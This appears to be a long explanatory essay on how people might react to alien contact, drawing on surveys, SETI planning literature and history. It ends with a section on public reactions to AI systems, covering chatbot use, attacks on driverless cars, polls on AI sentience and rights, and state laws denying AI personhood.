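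Astronomers discovered the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS on 1 July 2025 as it passed through the solar system, and the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb soon suggested that it might be a spacecraft, possibly a hostile one. *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025) sets out the idea and calls it "fun to pursue, irrespective of its likely validity". The paper lists unlikely features, such as a path unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, which it gives a probability of 0.005%. Such probabilities mean little when someone chooses the features after seeing the object, because almost any object is unusual in some way.

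Officials were not very alarmed. In *'We're not prepared!'* (Taylor, 2026), Loeb said he had asked the United Nations to set up a committee on how to respond to interstellar objects. The UN referred him to the International Astronomical Union, which said forming a committee would take two years.

A government shutdown in the United States then kept NASA from commenting for more than a month, and in the meantime celebrities and conspiracy theorists speculated about alien spacecraft (National Geographic, *We caught a view of an interstellar comet from Mars*). On 19 November NASA officials said that all the evidence pointed to a comet (Oelofse, 2025, *3I/ATLAS is a comet, not aliens, NASA says*). Radio astronomers also listened for transmissions with a 100-metre telescope and found nothing credible (*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, 2025).

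### Three studies of reactions to alien microbes

*How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies that relied mostly on software that calculates what percentage of the words in a text are on lists of positive, negative, reward-related and risk-related terms.

The first study covered 15 press articles: seven about the 1996 meteorite, six about a group of Earth-sized planets that NASA announced in 2017, and two about a star whose odd dimming had prompted talk of alien structures. The second asked Americans recruited online to imagine that scientists had just discovered microbes beyond Earth, and to describe how they and humanity would react. In the third, a new group read a *New York Times* article from either 1996, about the meteorite, or 2010, about a laboratory that had made a synthetic cell, and then wrote down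 their reactions.

| Text | Number | Positive words | Negative words | Reward words | Risk words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press articles | 15 | 1.33% | 0.50% | 0.44% | 0.12% |
| Own imagined reaction | 501 | 5.14% | 1.32% | 1.89% | 0.30% |
| Humanity's imagined reaction | 501 | 3.81% | 2.97% | 1.52% | 0.46% |
| Reaction to the meteorite article | 256 | 4.69% | 0.52% | 1.33% | 0.26% |
| Reaction to the synthetic cell article | 249 | 5.10% | 2.01% | 1.88% | 1.05% |

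Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every group of texts. This is partly because people write positively about most things, so the article about the synthetic cell is a useful comparison. Its readers used about as many positive words as readers of the meteorite article, but nearly four times as many negative ones. They may have been more uneasy about life that people had made than about fossils from Mars, although the difference in overall positivity was only marginally significant.

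Participants in the second study also rated two statements about how they would react, on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The average was 2.52 for being excited about rewards and 4.00 for being concerned about risks. Unless the published description has the scale backwards, participants agreed more with the statement about rewards, which fits the word counts. Kwon and colleagues, however, concluded that people saw more risk than reward.

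Kwon and colleagues describe the third study as a test of reactions to an actual announcement. The article was real, but participants read it in 2017, 21 years after it came out, with the date and source removed. Anyone who followed the news would have known that scientists had not confirmed life on Mars. The study is better evidence of how people respond to an interesting article than of how they would respond to a discovery.

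### Religious believers

In 2008 the theologian Ted Peters surveyed about 1,300 people, who were not a random sample, on whether the discovery of extraterrestrials would undermine religious faith. In each of seven religious groups (Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Orthodox Christians, Mormons, Jews and Buddhists), more than 80% of respondents said the discovery would not cause a crisis in their own beliefs, according to Science and Religion Today (2008). Nonreligious respondents were more likely than believers to predict trouble for religion.

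Counterbalance's *The Peters ETI Religious Crisis Survey* reports that belief in extraterrestrials was already common among the respondents. Others already had a different explanation for any aliens that might appear. One evangelical wrote that there were no physical aliens and that Satan would try to deceive the world by posing as one. He would probably keep his faith if aliens landed, but he would take them for demons. Like the Etoro, who took Jack Hides's patrol for spirits, he could fit strangers into his existing beliefs and still be very frightened of them.

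The survey did not treat fundamentalists as a separate group, and its seven groups did not include Muslims or Hindus, who make up a large share of the world's believers.

### Recent polls

In February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to release their files on unidentified flying objects (UFOs), and the first batch came out in May. In June, CBS News (2026) asked 2,023 American adults how they would feel about meeting intelligent beings from other planets if some were on Earth. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

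| Feeling | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 67% | 71% | 64% |
| Nervous | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| Excited | 32% | 36% | 29% |
| Scared | 31% | 23% | 38% |
| Vulnerable | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Calm | 14% | 17% | 11% |

The percentages for "curious" and "nervous" add up to more than 100, so at least 14% of respondents chose both. This overlap doesn't appear when pollsters allow only one answer. In a July survey of over 2,000 Americans, 38% said their first response to confirmed extraterrestrial life would be curiosity and 17% said fear, according to The Debrief's *New Survey Suggests Gen Z Are More Likely to Believe in Aliens*.

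People are less optimistic about the consequences of alien contact than about how they themselves would feel. In a YouGov poll of 1,114 adults in November 2025, 29% thought a visit by aliens would have a negative effect on human civilisation and 14% a positive one. More than half thought aliens would probably bring new diseases. Respondents were split on whether meeting aliens would unite the world (28%) or divide it further (22%).

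People also expect to react better than others would. In the survey that The Debrief reported, 55% thought society was not prepared for confirmation of alien life. Participants in Kwon and colleagues' second study expected humanity to react less positively than they would themselves. If most people say they would be curious but everyone else would panic, some of them must be wrong about themselves or about other people. Reactions to the real alarms since 1967 suggest that they underestimate other people, at least when the news is about something far away.

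Tens of millions of Americans apparently believe that aliens have already come. In the CBS News poll, 21% said there had already been contact, and 51% thought alien spacecraft might sometimes explain UFO reports. Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) reports a lower figure of 37%, but Gallup asked whether some UFOs *have been* alien spacecraft and recorded people who had no opinion. Kwon and colleagues point out that such beliefs have not led to panic or social breakdown.

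These beliefs do seem to go with distrust. Gallup found that 78% of Americans think the government knows more about UFOs than it is telling them, up from 68% in 2019, even though the government was publishing its UFO files at the time. In a CBS News poll, only 29% said the files and videos had made them more likely to believe aliens had visited, and 57% said they had made no difference. A government that announced a real discovery might therefore have as much trouble with people who thought it was hiding something as with people who were afraid.

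### Why a real arrival could be different

Distance could explain much of the calm. The Moon people, the pulsar, the meteorite microbes and K2-18b were far away, long dead or both. People fled only in response to the two radio plays, which described attackers a short drive from the listeners. Kwon and colleagues asked about microbes because microbes are more likely to be found than intelligent beings, and they warn that people might react very differently to intelligent beings. Their participants were also all in the United States, as were those in the recent polls.

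People are also poor at predicting their own feelings. In research that Kwon and colleagues cite, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others found that people overestimate how long they will be unhappy after a setback such as the end of a relationship. Someone who expects to be terrified of aliens might get used to them within weeks, as many New Guinea highlanders got used to the Australians, and someone who expects to be fascinated might lose interest just as quickly.

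Finally, respondents had nothing to lose, because none of the surveys described visitors who wanted land, competed for jobs or gave weapons to a rival country. In earlier encounters, people's first feelings about strangers often mattered less than what they later stood to gain or lose from them. Montesinos's sermon angered the settlers of Santo Domingo because it threatened their supply of labour, and the shooting on the way to Mount Hagen in 1933 started when highlanders began to take the carriers' goods.

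## What contact planners infer from human history

Since 1960 a small number of researchers have tried to work out what people and governments would do if astronomers found another civilisation. Most work in or advise SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They have no case of contact to study, so many have turned to the history of meetings between human societies. Others in the field think the comparison is misleading.

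### Two pages in the Brookings report

In November 1959 NASA asked the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, to propose studies of how peaceful activity in space might affect society. The team interviewed more than 200 people and delivered its report a year later. In *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) explained that they were posing questions, not predicting what would happen. They declined to propose research on face-to-face meetings with extraterrestrials, because such meetings would change the world too much for the research to be worthwhile.

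Only about two of the report's 186 pages concern the discovery of extraterrestrial life, according to Brookings' *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. The team thought a discovery would most likely come by radio. The discovery might make people feel more united, or it might become a fact of life that called for no action, since messages would take so long to cross space. The team recommended studying how peoples and their leaders behave during dramatic and unfamiliar events, partly to work out how governments might share or withhold the news.

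The best-known sentence in those pages, as quoted on the science reference site daviddarling.info, says that anthropologists know of many societies, "sure of their place in the universe", that "disintegrated when they had to associate with previously unfamiliar societies". The team thought people might quickly get used to the discovery of simple life, but that an intelligence superior to ours could have deeper effects.

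The sentence describes societies that "had to associate" with the people who arrived, as the Mexica and the Yanomami did. Nobody has to associate with the source of a radio signal. The sentence also attributes the collapse to unfamiliar ideas and ways of life, but in the best-documented cases, disease, forced labour and the loss of land caused much of the damage, and a signal brings none of these. Even many examples of collapse don't establish how often it happens without a count of the contacts that ended differently.

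### The workshops of 1991–92

NASA returned to the subject shortly before it began its own search for signals, and sponsored a series of workshops on what a successful search would mean for society. The workshops produced what is usually called the Billingham report. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) quotes the report's warning that there are "no historic events that are exactly analogous" to a detection. The report said that news of an advanced civilisation might set off "millennial enthusiasm or catastrophic anxiety". But it also said that many contacts between human societies had benefited both sides, and that reactions would probably vary a great deal around the world.

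No two historical events are exactly analogous either, so that warning alone would rule out learning anything from the past. The claim about mutual benefit is more useful, but it is hard to apply to particular cases because whether both sides benefited depends on the date at which we judge. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think they had gained from meeting the Spaniards. Eighty years later, after epidemics had killed most of the Native population, their descendants had much less reason to think so.

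### What the visitors want

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complained that earlier writers tended to pick one scenario that suited their own hopes or fears. They collected as many scenarios as they could and sorted them by whether the result would be good, neutral or bad for humanity, dividing the bad outcomes into intentional and unintentional harm. The smallpox that the Spaniards brought to Mexico is a historical example of unintentional harm. More of the scenarios were harmful than beneficial, but Baum and colleagues did not estimate probabilities, and they warned that the tally of scenarios does not show how likely harm is.

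Contact planners have given two reasons to think that another civilisation would be far stronger than ours. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation we meet has probably had advanced technology for much longer. And if it can send messages or travel between the stars, it can already do things that we can't. If both points are right, what happens to humans depends mainly on what the other civilisation wants.

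Baum and colleagues asked what ethics extraterrestrials might have. They call a civilisation selfish if it values only its own interests for their own sake, and universalist if it values the same things equally wherever they occur. Suppose visitors could do something that would gain them 3 units of whatever they value, but humans would lose 10. Only selfish visitors would do it. If the visitors would gain 10 and humans would lose 3, both kinds would do it. Universalist visitors would therefore be safer for humans than selfish ones, but they could still harm us.

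History suggests that the visitors' stated ethics would be a poor guide to their conduct. Sepúlveda argued that conquest was for the good of the conquered, and the Crown banned slavery while its officials drafted men for the mines. Baum and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that a civilisation would act as one, though they acknowledged that its members might disagree, as humans do. The Spaniards included both Las Casas and the settlers who wanted him silenced. Contact could also affect groups of humans differently. The same expedition destroyed the Mexica state and rewarded Tlaxcala, at least for a while, and a table with a single entry for "Native Americans" would have hidden that difference.

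### Combining the variables

*On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) uses a more mechanical method to avoid focusing on a single scenario. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1930s. The planner lists the features that can vary and the possible values of each, then considers every combination. Voros's two simplest features describe the sign that reveals extraterrestrial life, which can be electromagnetic or physical, and deliberate or incidental, giving four cases.

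| | Deliberate | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | A radio message aimed at Earth | Another planet's broadcasts leaking into space |
| Physical | A probe built to be found | A fossil or a ruin |

An object seen through a telescope still counts as physical, because the light only carries information about it. By that rule, the gas that astronomers thought they had detected on K2-18b would have been a physical, incidental sign.

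Multiplying together the number of values for each feature gives the number of combinations. Adding a third feature, such as whether the sign is inside or outside the solar system, would turn four cases into eight, and seven features with three values each would give 3^7, or 2,187. Voros used seven features with between two and six values, including how close the discovery is and how complex the life is. He kept the number down so that a person could still picture each scenario as a whole. Planners who use this method normally start by removing combinations that seem contradictory. Voros kept them because nobody knows enough about extraterrestrials to be sure which ones are impossible.

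The method is useful for checking whether a precedent fits a scenario, but it does not estimate how likely the scenario is or how people would react to it. Columbus, Cortés and the Leahys all belong to the part of the table where the sign is physical, and all were close by. The best precedent for a distant radio signal is the discovery of the first pulsar, which alarmed hardly anyone.

### Would governments fight over a signal?

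Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued in 2020 that a discovery could be dangerous even if the extraterrestrials did nothing, because of how governments would respond. They assumed a strict version of *realpolitik*, in which states pursue power and give way only to greater power. An alien civilisation would probably be so advanced that even science it considered trivial might let one country dominate the rest. By their count, only about a dozen observatories could exchange messages with another star. Governments might therefore try to seize control of the conversation, or fear that a rival was about to. They recommended guarding radio telescopes, their staff and the staff's families, and learning from the security at nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories.

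Wright and colleagues replied that a monopoly is very unlikely. It would require a signal that was nearby, deliberate, intelligible and full of information. The signal would also have to be strong enough to carry that information but too weak for ordinary dishes to pick up. A few exchanges would have to reveal new physics that was powerful enough to dominate the world and simple enough for us to use soon. They counted nine conditions. If each had an even chance and none depended on the others, all nine would hold about once in 500 cases. The real conditions are partly connected and nobody knows their probabilities, but the example shows how quickly the odds fall as requirements are added.

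They had practical objections as well. Astronomers need large, versatile telescopes to search for an unknown signal, but once they know its position and frequency, much simpler equipment will do. Wright and colleagues put the cost of a suitable receiver at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, which many governments, companies and universities could afford. A conversation would also be slow, giving rivals plenty of time to build their own equipment. The nearest star is about four light-years away, so an answer would take at least eight years, and most of the stars astronomers search are at least 200 light-years away. Even useful knowledge might not help whoever got it first, just as medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons.

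Finally, they questioned the account of what states want. A government that hid the discovery would give up the prestige of announcing it. Fusion could bring great power to whoever masters it, yet China and the United States both belong to ITER, an international fusion project whose treaty requires the partners to share results.

Wright and colleagues conceded that a government could start a conflict because it believed that it or a rival had a chance of a monopoly, even if neither did. They argued that the proposed security measures could encourage this belief, since other governments might conclude that an observatory had found something if soldiers suddenly surrounded it. Secrecy would also be hard to keep. Spies passed on the designs of the first nuclear weapons within a few years. Wright and colleagues recommended releasing raw data as soon as possible, exchanging scientists between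 countries and teaching officials how the search works.

The New Guinea highlands offer some support to each side. Communities there tried to stop the Leahys' shells and steel from reaching their rivals, which is the motive Wisian and Traphagan expected. They could do this by physically blocking the way, but nobody can block a radio signal from another star, because it reaches half the Earth at once and the other half as the planet turns.

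A race to use the signal is more plausible than a monopoly on it. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) pointed out that a message with useful content would be worth competing over even if everyone received it, because the advantage would go to whoever decoded and applied it first. He thinks earlier writers paid too little attention to companies. Some already have the computing power, AI systems and antennas to work on a signal, and they would have no duty to publish what they found.

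Decoding might take a long time. In an exercise called *A Sign in Space*, artists and scientists released a simulated alien message to the public. Thousands of volunteers extracted it within days, but decoding the image inside, a diagram of amino acids, took another year. Garrett also warns that AI systems trained on human languages and pictures could produce fluent but wrong translations. False claims about what a message contained would probably spread long before anyone used it to build anything.

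### Popular versions of history

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who has asked whether past contacts supply evidence or only rhetoric, also doubts that people would respond to the facts of a discovery. In a 2013 passage that Wright and colleagues quote, she wrote that in most imaginable cases people would be dealing with "distorted and refracted and fractured cultural representations" of those facts. She argued that popular culture has depicted contact so often that these depictions would have more influence than almost anything else.

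She returned to the problem in a March 2026 talk. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) reports her argument that archaeologists learn to resist telling stories about people they can't interview. SETI researchers have even less evidence, and their speculation may shape how everyone interprets a real discovery.

Some of these stories come from one-sided versions of human history. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, found several in the field's own literature. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that any older civilisation would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" leaves out everyone who was colonised. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compared future settlers in space to the *Mayflower*'s passengers, whom he described as "eggheads". More than half of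 the *Mayflower*'s passengers died within six months of settling at Plymouth. Clarke's version leaves out the Wampanoag, who taught the colonists how to farm and hunt the local food.

Wright and Oman-Reagan also object to treating an entire species as if it had one culture and to ranking civilisations from primitive to advanced, a nineteenth-century habit that social scientists have given up. Baum and colleagues' argument for expecting aliens to be stronger than humans mostly survives these criticisms, because it depends on how recently humans invented radio, not on a ranking of cultures. Their comparison between a civilisation that grows too fast and Easter Island is weaker, because it relies on the popular account in which the islanders ruined their own society by destroying its environment. Many archaeologists now reject that account and blame the slave raids and diseases that followed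 European contact.

More accurate history would help planners more than no history. A planner who thinks Moctezuma took Cortés for a god will worry that people will be awed by the newcomers, while one who has read about Tlaxcala, which joined Cortés against the Aztecs, will worry about alliances and rivalries. Planners who gave up historical analogies would still be influenced by films about alien contact.

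### The post-detection protocol

The field's main plan for a discovery does not rely on any historical analogy. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body based in Paris, adopted its first post-detection protocol in 1989 and a shorter version in 2010. The current text is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated 1 June. It asks scientists to take these steps:

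1. Check the evidence, ideally with other organisations that use different instruments. Scientists have no duty to disclose this work until they have confirmed a discovery.
2. Once the investigators agree that the evidence is credible, promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The discoverers should have the chance to announce it first.
3. Publish a peer-reviewed report with the data, the methods and any message content, and store the data in at least two places.
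4. If the evidence is a signal, seek international agreement to protect its frequencies from interference.
5. Send no reply until international consultations have considered whether to answer and what to say.

The 2010 version was mainly about radio. The new one covers any sign of alien technology, including lasers, waste heat and artefacts, and it asks institutions to protect researchers from harm. Garrett, who led the revision, said in a press release that unverified claims could "trigger confusion or panic" (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). Earlier false reports give more reason to expect confusion than panic.

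The press release also says that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved. That seems to be the number the drafters invited to comment in August 2025. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 people responded. Most liked the draft, but the wording on replying to a signal was still under discussion that autumn. A 2024 draft had been stricter than the 2010 text, and the drafters then tried milder language before settling on the present rule.

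### What the protocol leaves undecided

The declaration has no legal force. Its drafters chose not to ask organisations to sign it and described it as the shared responsibility of the SETI community. Garrett acknowledges that neither governments nor companies are parties to it. The promised code of conduct and detailed guidelines are still to come, although researchers presented drafts on communication and on scientists' safety in 2026. The declaration has no steps for dealing with extraterrestrials who arrive in person, and it excludes reports of unidentified objects in the Earth's atmosphere.

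The largest gap concerns replies. The declaration says that consultations should go through the United Nations and other representative bodies, but it leaves the procedure to a separate agreement that does not yet exist. Nobody has settled who would take part, how they would decide or what would happen if they could not agree. The Billingham report quoted a warning that it would be unwise to ask for special rules before a discovery. Waiting would leave negotiators to agree on a procedure while the whole world watched, although a few years of argument would matter little if the senders were 200 light-years away and we had to wait four centuries for their answer.

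The protocol also does not apply to messages that people send before any discovery. Astronomers sent the first in 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, and private groups have sent others since. Wright and colleagues note that anyone whose message gets an answer will already have chosen what to say on behalf of Earth. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, which promotes such messages, defends sending them. He says in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) that the United Nations and similar bodies have refused to make the subject a priority and will pay attention only after a detection. By then, scientists who followed the protocol would have published their data, and anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could reply without waiting for the United Nations.

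## How people have responded to AI systems so far

When the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could talk to it immediately, whereas a message from another star could take years to decode. Writers disagree about whether such programs resemble a new species, but people's reactions to them are easy to observe. Pollsters began asking Americans about machines with feelings in 2021, so this case, unlike any of the earlier ones, has a measurement from before ChatGPT's release. People are still reacting, and what they tell pollsters often differs from what they do.

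### Use and indifference

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two counts overlap.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend on the question. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 23% used it regularly, while *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots at all, up from 33% in 2024. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used a chatbot in the past week. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in three months, so wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap.

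Most of this use is mundane. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to look for information, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Chat records show a similar pattern. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of messages and found that 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so even 1.9% came to nearly 50 million a day.

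Many people have hardly reacted. About half of the adults in Pew Research Center's survey did not use chatbots. Most of those who did said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 34% of voters said AI had not yet changed their daily lives much. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Most people seem to treat AI as a product they use or ignore, and they have not had to decide what kind of being it is.

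### Attachment to a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most people knew as ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still have been several hundred thousand people, and thousands of them signed petitions.

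Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that some people had built their work around the model and others had formed a bond with it. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. The campaign is better evidence of how much people valued the model than of what they thought it was, since people also grieve for houses and cancelled television series.

How a company presents a chatbot affects what people think it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to watch a short video describing language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. Chatbot users learn about chatbots largely from the companies that sell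 them, whereas the highlanders of New Guinea had to work out for themselves what the Leahys were.

Governments have started to treat users' emotional attachment to chatbots as a product hazard. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, and companies face penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

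### Hostility

People have physically attacked driverless cars more often than most other AI systems, perhaps because the cars are large, valuable and on the street. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded at least 21 attacks on vans run by the driverless-car company Waymo in the two years to late 2018. People threw rocks and slashed tyres, and one man pointed a gun at the employee inside a van. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd there burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024, and people in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids.

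People have attacked self-driving cars for different reasons. An armed man in Arizona was angry that one of Uber's self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian in a nearby city. Activists in San Francisco wanted fewer cars of any kind. Some people in Los Angeles objected that police could ask Waymo for video from its cameras, and others may just have wanted something to burn. None of these motives required believing that a car had a mind. The attacks were rare compared with ordinary use. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

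Opponents of AI have mostly used lawful methods. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. People who object to AI live under the same laws as the companies that make it, so they have ways of resisting that hosts in the earlier cases, such as the Mexica, lacked.

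The wider public seems less radical than the lawsuit. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

### Do people think AI systems have experiences?

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that one of the company's language models was sentient, or able to have feelings. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. The share of people who think today's systems are sentient depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

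| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, November 2026, 1,344 US adults | Are any existing AIs sentient? | 17% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024, 825 US adults | How likely is it that some AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Colombatto and Fleming, published 2024, 300 US adults | How far is ChatGPT capable of experience, on a 100-point scale? | About two thirds above the lowest point |

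The first figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The second comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the third as a majority attributing "some degree" of experience to ChatGPT. This sounds the most dramatic of the three, but someone who rates ChatGPT at 5 out of 100 is expressing doubt more than belief.

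A yes-or-no question can also hide how many people are unsure. In the 2024 wave of the AIMS survey, 17% said sentient AIs already existed, 45% said they did not, and 38% were unsure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared that wave with a sample from Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants. The Prolific users had more experience of AI, and only 11% said sentient AIs existed. Experiments that recruit from such sites may therefore misrepresent the general public.

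The proportion of Americans who think some AI is sentient barely changed between 2021 (18%) and 2026 (17%), even though chatbots became far more capable and fluent. People credited AI with more emotion and feeling just after ChatGPT appeared, but by 2026 their answers had returned to 2021 levels. Familiarity may have weakened the effect of a machine that talks, just as people in Goroka stopped believing the Australians were spirits.

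Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers the same questions as the public. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 1%, compared with the public's 5%. For 2034, the median estimates rose to 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. For 2100, they were 70% among researchers and 60% among the public.

### What would a sentient AI deserve?

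The AIMS survey also asks how people should treat any AIs that are sentient. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, asked the same 86 questions of separate national samples of 1,099 to 1,344 adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The margin of error is about three percentage points.

| Statement | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2026 |
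|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Supports welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs would be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |
| Supports a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

*Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 31% of Americans surveyed in 2026 supported legal rights for AI and 37% would include it in humanity's "moral circle". The 2024 report counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out people with no opinion, so all these percentages may overstate how firm people's views are. The organisation would presumably have preferred to report the opposite trend, so its own interest is no reason to doubt this one.

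Most of these questions ask people to suppose that an AI is sentient, so the fall in concern means people have come to think a sentient machine would deserve less concern, not that they increasingly doubt machines can feel. Participants in Piazza and Loughnan's experiments did something similar when they ignored evidence that pigs are clever. As concern for AI fell, more people came to see sentient machines as dangerous. That is a plausible cause, but five surveys of different people cannot prove it.

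About 85% of respondents in 2026 wanted AI to be subservient to humans. At least roughly half of the sample must have wanted this and also agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, even if everyone who denied that they deserve respect was among the 85%. Like the Spanish Crown, many Americans evidently see no conflict between respecting a being and keeping it subordinate.

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, above its median forecast for 2100. AI researchers gave a median of 65%, slightly below their forecast. These figures suggest that the typical member of the public would still not be confident enough in 2100 to give an AI some moral consideration, though the two medians may not describe the same people.

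Both groups were more willing to give AIs with subjective experience duties than rights. Most thought these AIs should behave honestly and be held accountable for their actions, while civil and political rights were among the least popular proposals. Support for protecting the AIs' welfare was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

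People who rely on AI personally may be more willing to grant it rights. In September 2025, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) surveyed 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38% thought very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought they should eventually have rights like those of humans, and 34% thought they should have none. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers behind AIMS, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who oppose it outright.

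Commentators are already taking sides on AI rights. The historian Dagomar Degroot sees echoes of colonialism in how people exploit increasingly capable machines, and argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026) that humans should consider the machines' needs as well as their own. McCarthy takes the other side in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, arguing that nobody can be cruel to a toaster because inanimate objects feel no pain. Many defenders of AI rights would agree that toasters feel no pain, but they dispute whether the same will be true of future machines.

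### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have barred AI from legal personhood.

| State | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A similar exclusion |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Government bodies may not recognise AI, animals, land, weather and other listed things as legal persons |
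| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any machine |
| Oklahoma | The House voted for it 94 to 2 in March 2026; no final Senate vote recorded | No personhood for AI |
| Ohio | Three committee hearings in late 2025; no vote listed | AI is "nonsentient" and may not marry, own property or run a company |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also lists bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. It describes Tennessee's bill as pending, but according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the bill became law in April after the state House passed it 93 to 2.

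The earliest of these laws were hardly a reaction to AI. Idaho's took effect before ChatGPT existed. Its text, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, deals with AI in the same sentence as animals and rivers, and also protects the personhood of companies. Washington's bill came after the city of Everett voted to give a river legal rights, and the bill's sponsor was attacking what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". Three of the bills copy Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, which includes AI and atmospheric gases.

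Newer bills respond to chatbots. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill pointed to robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and to chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes him as saying AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

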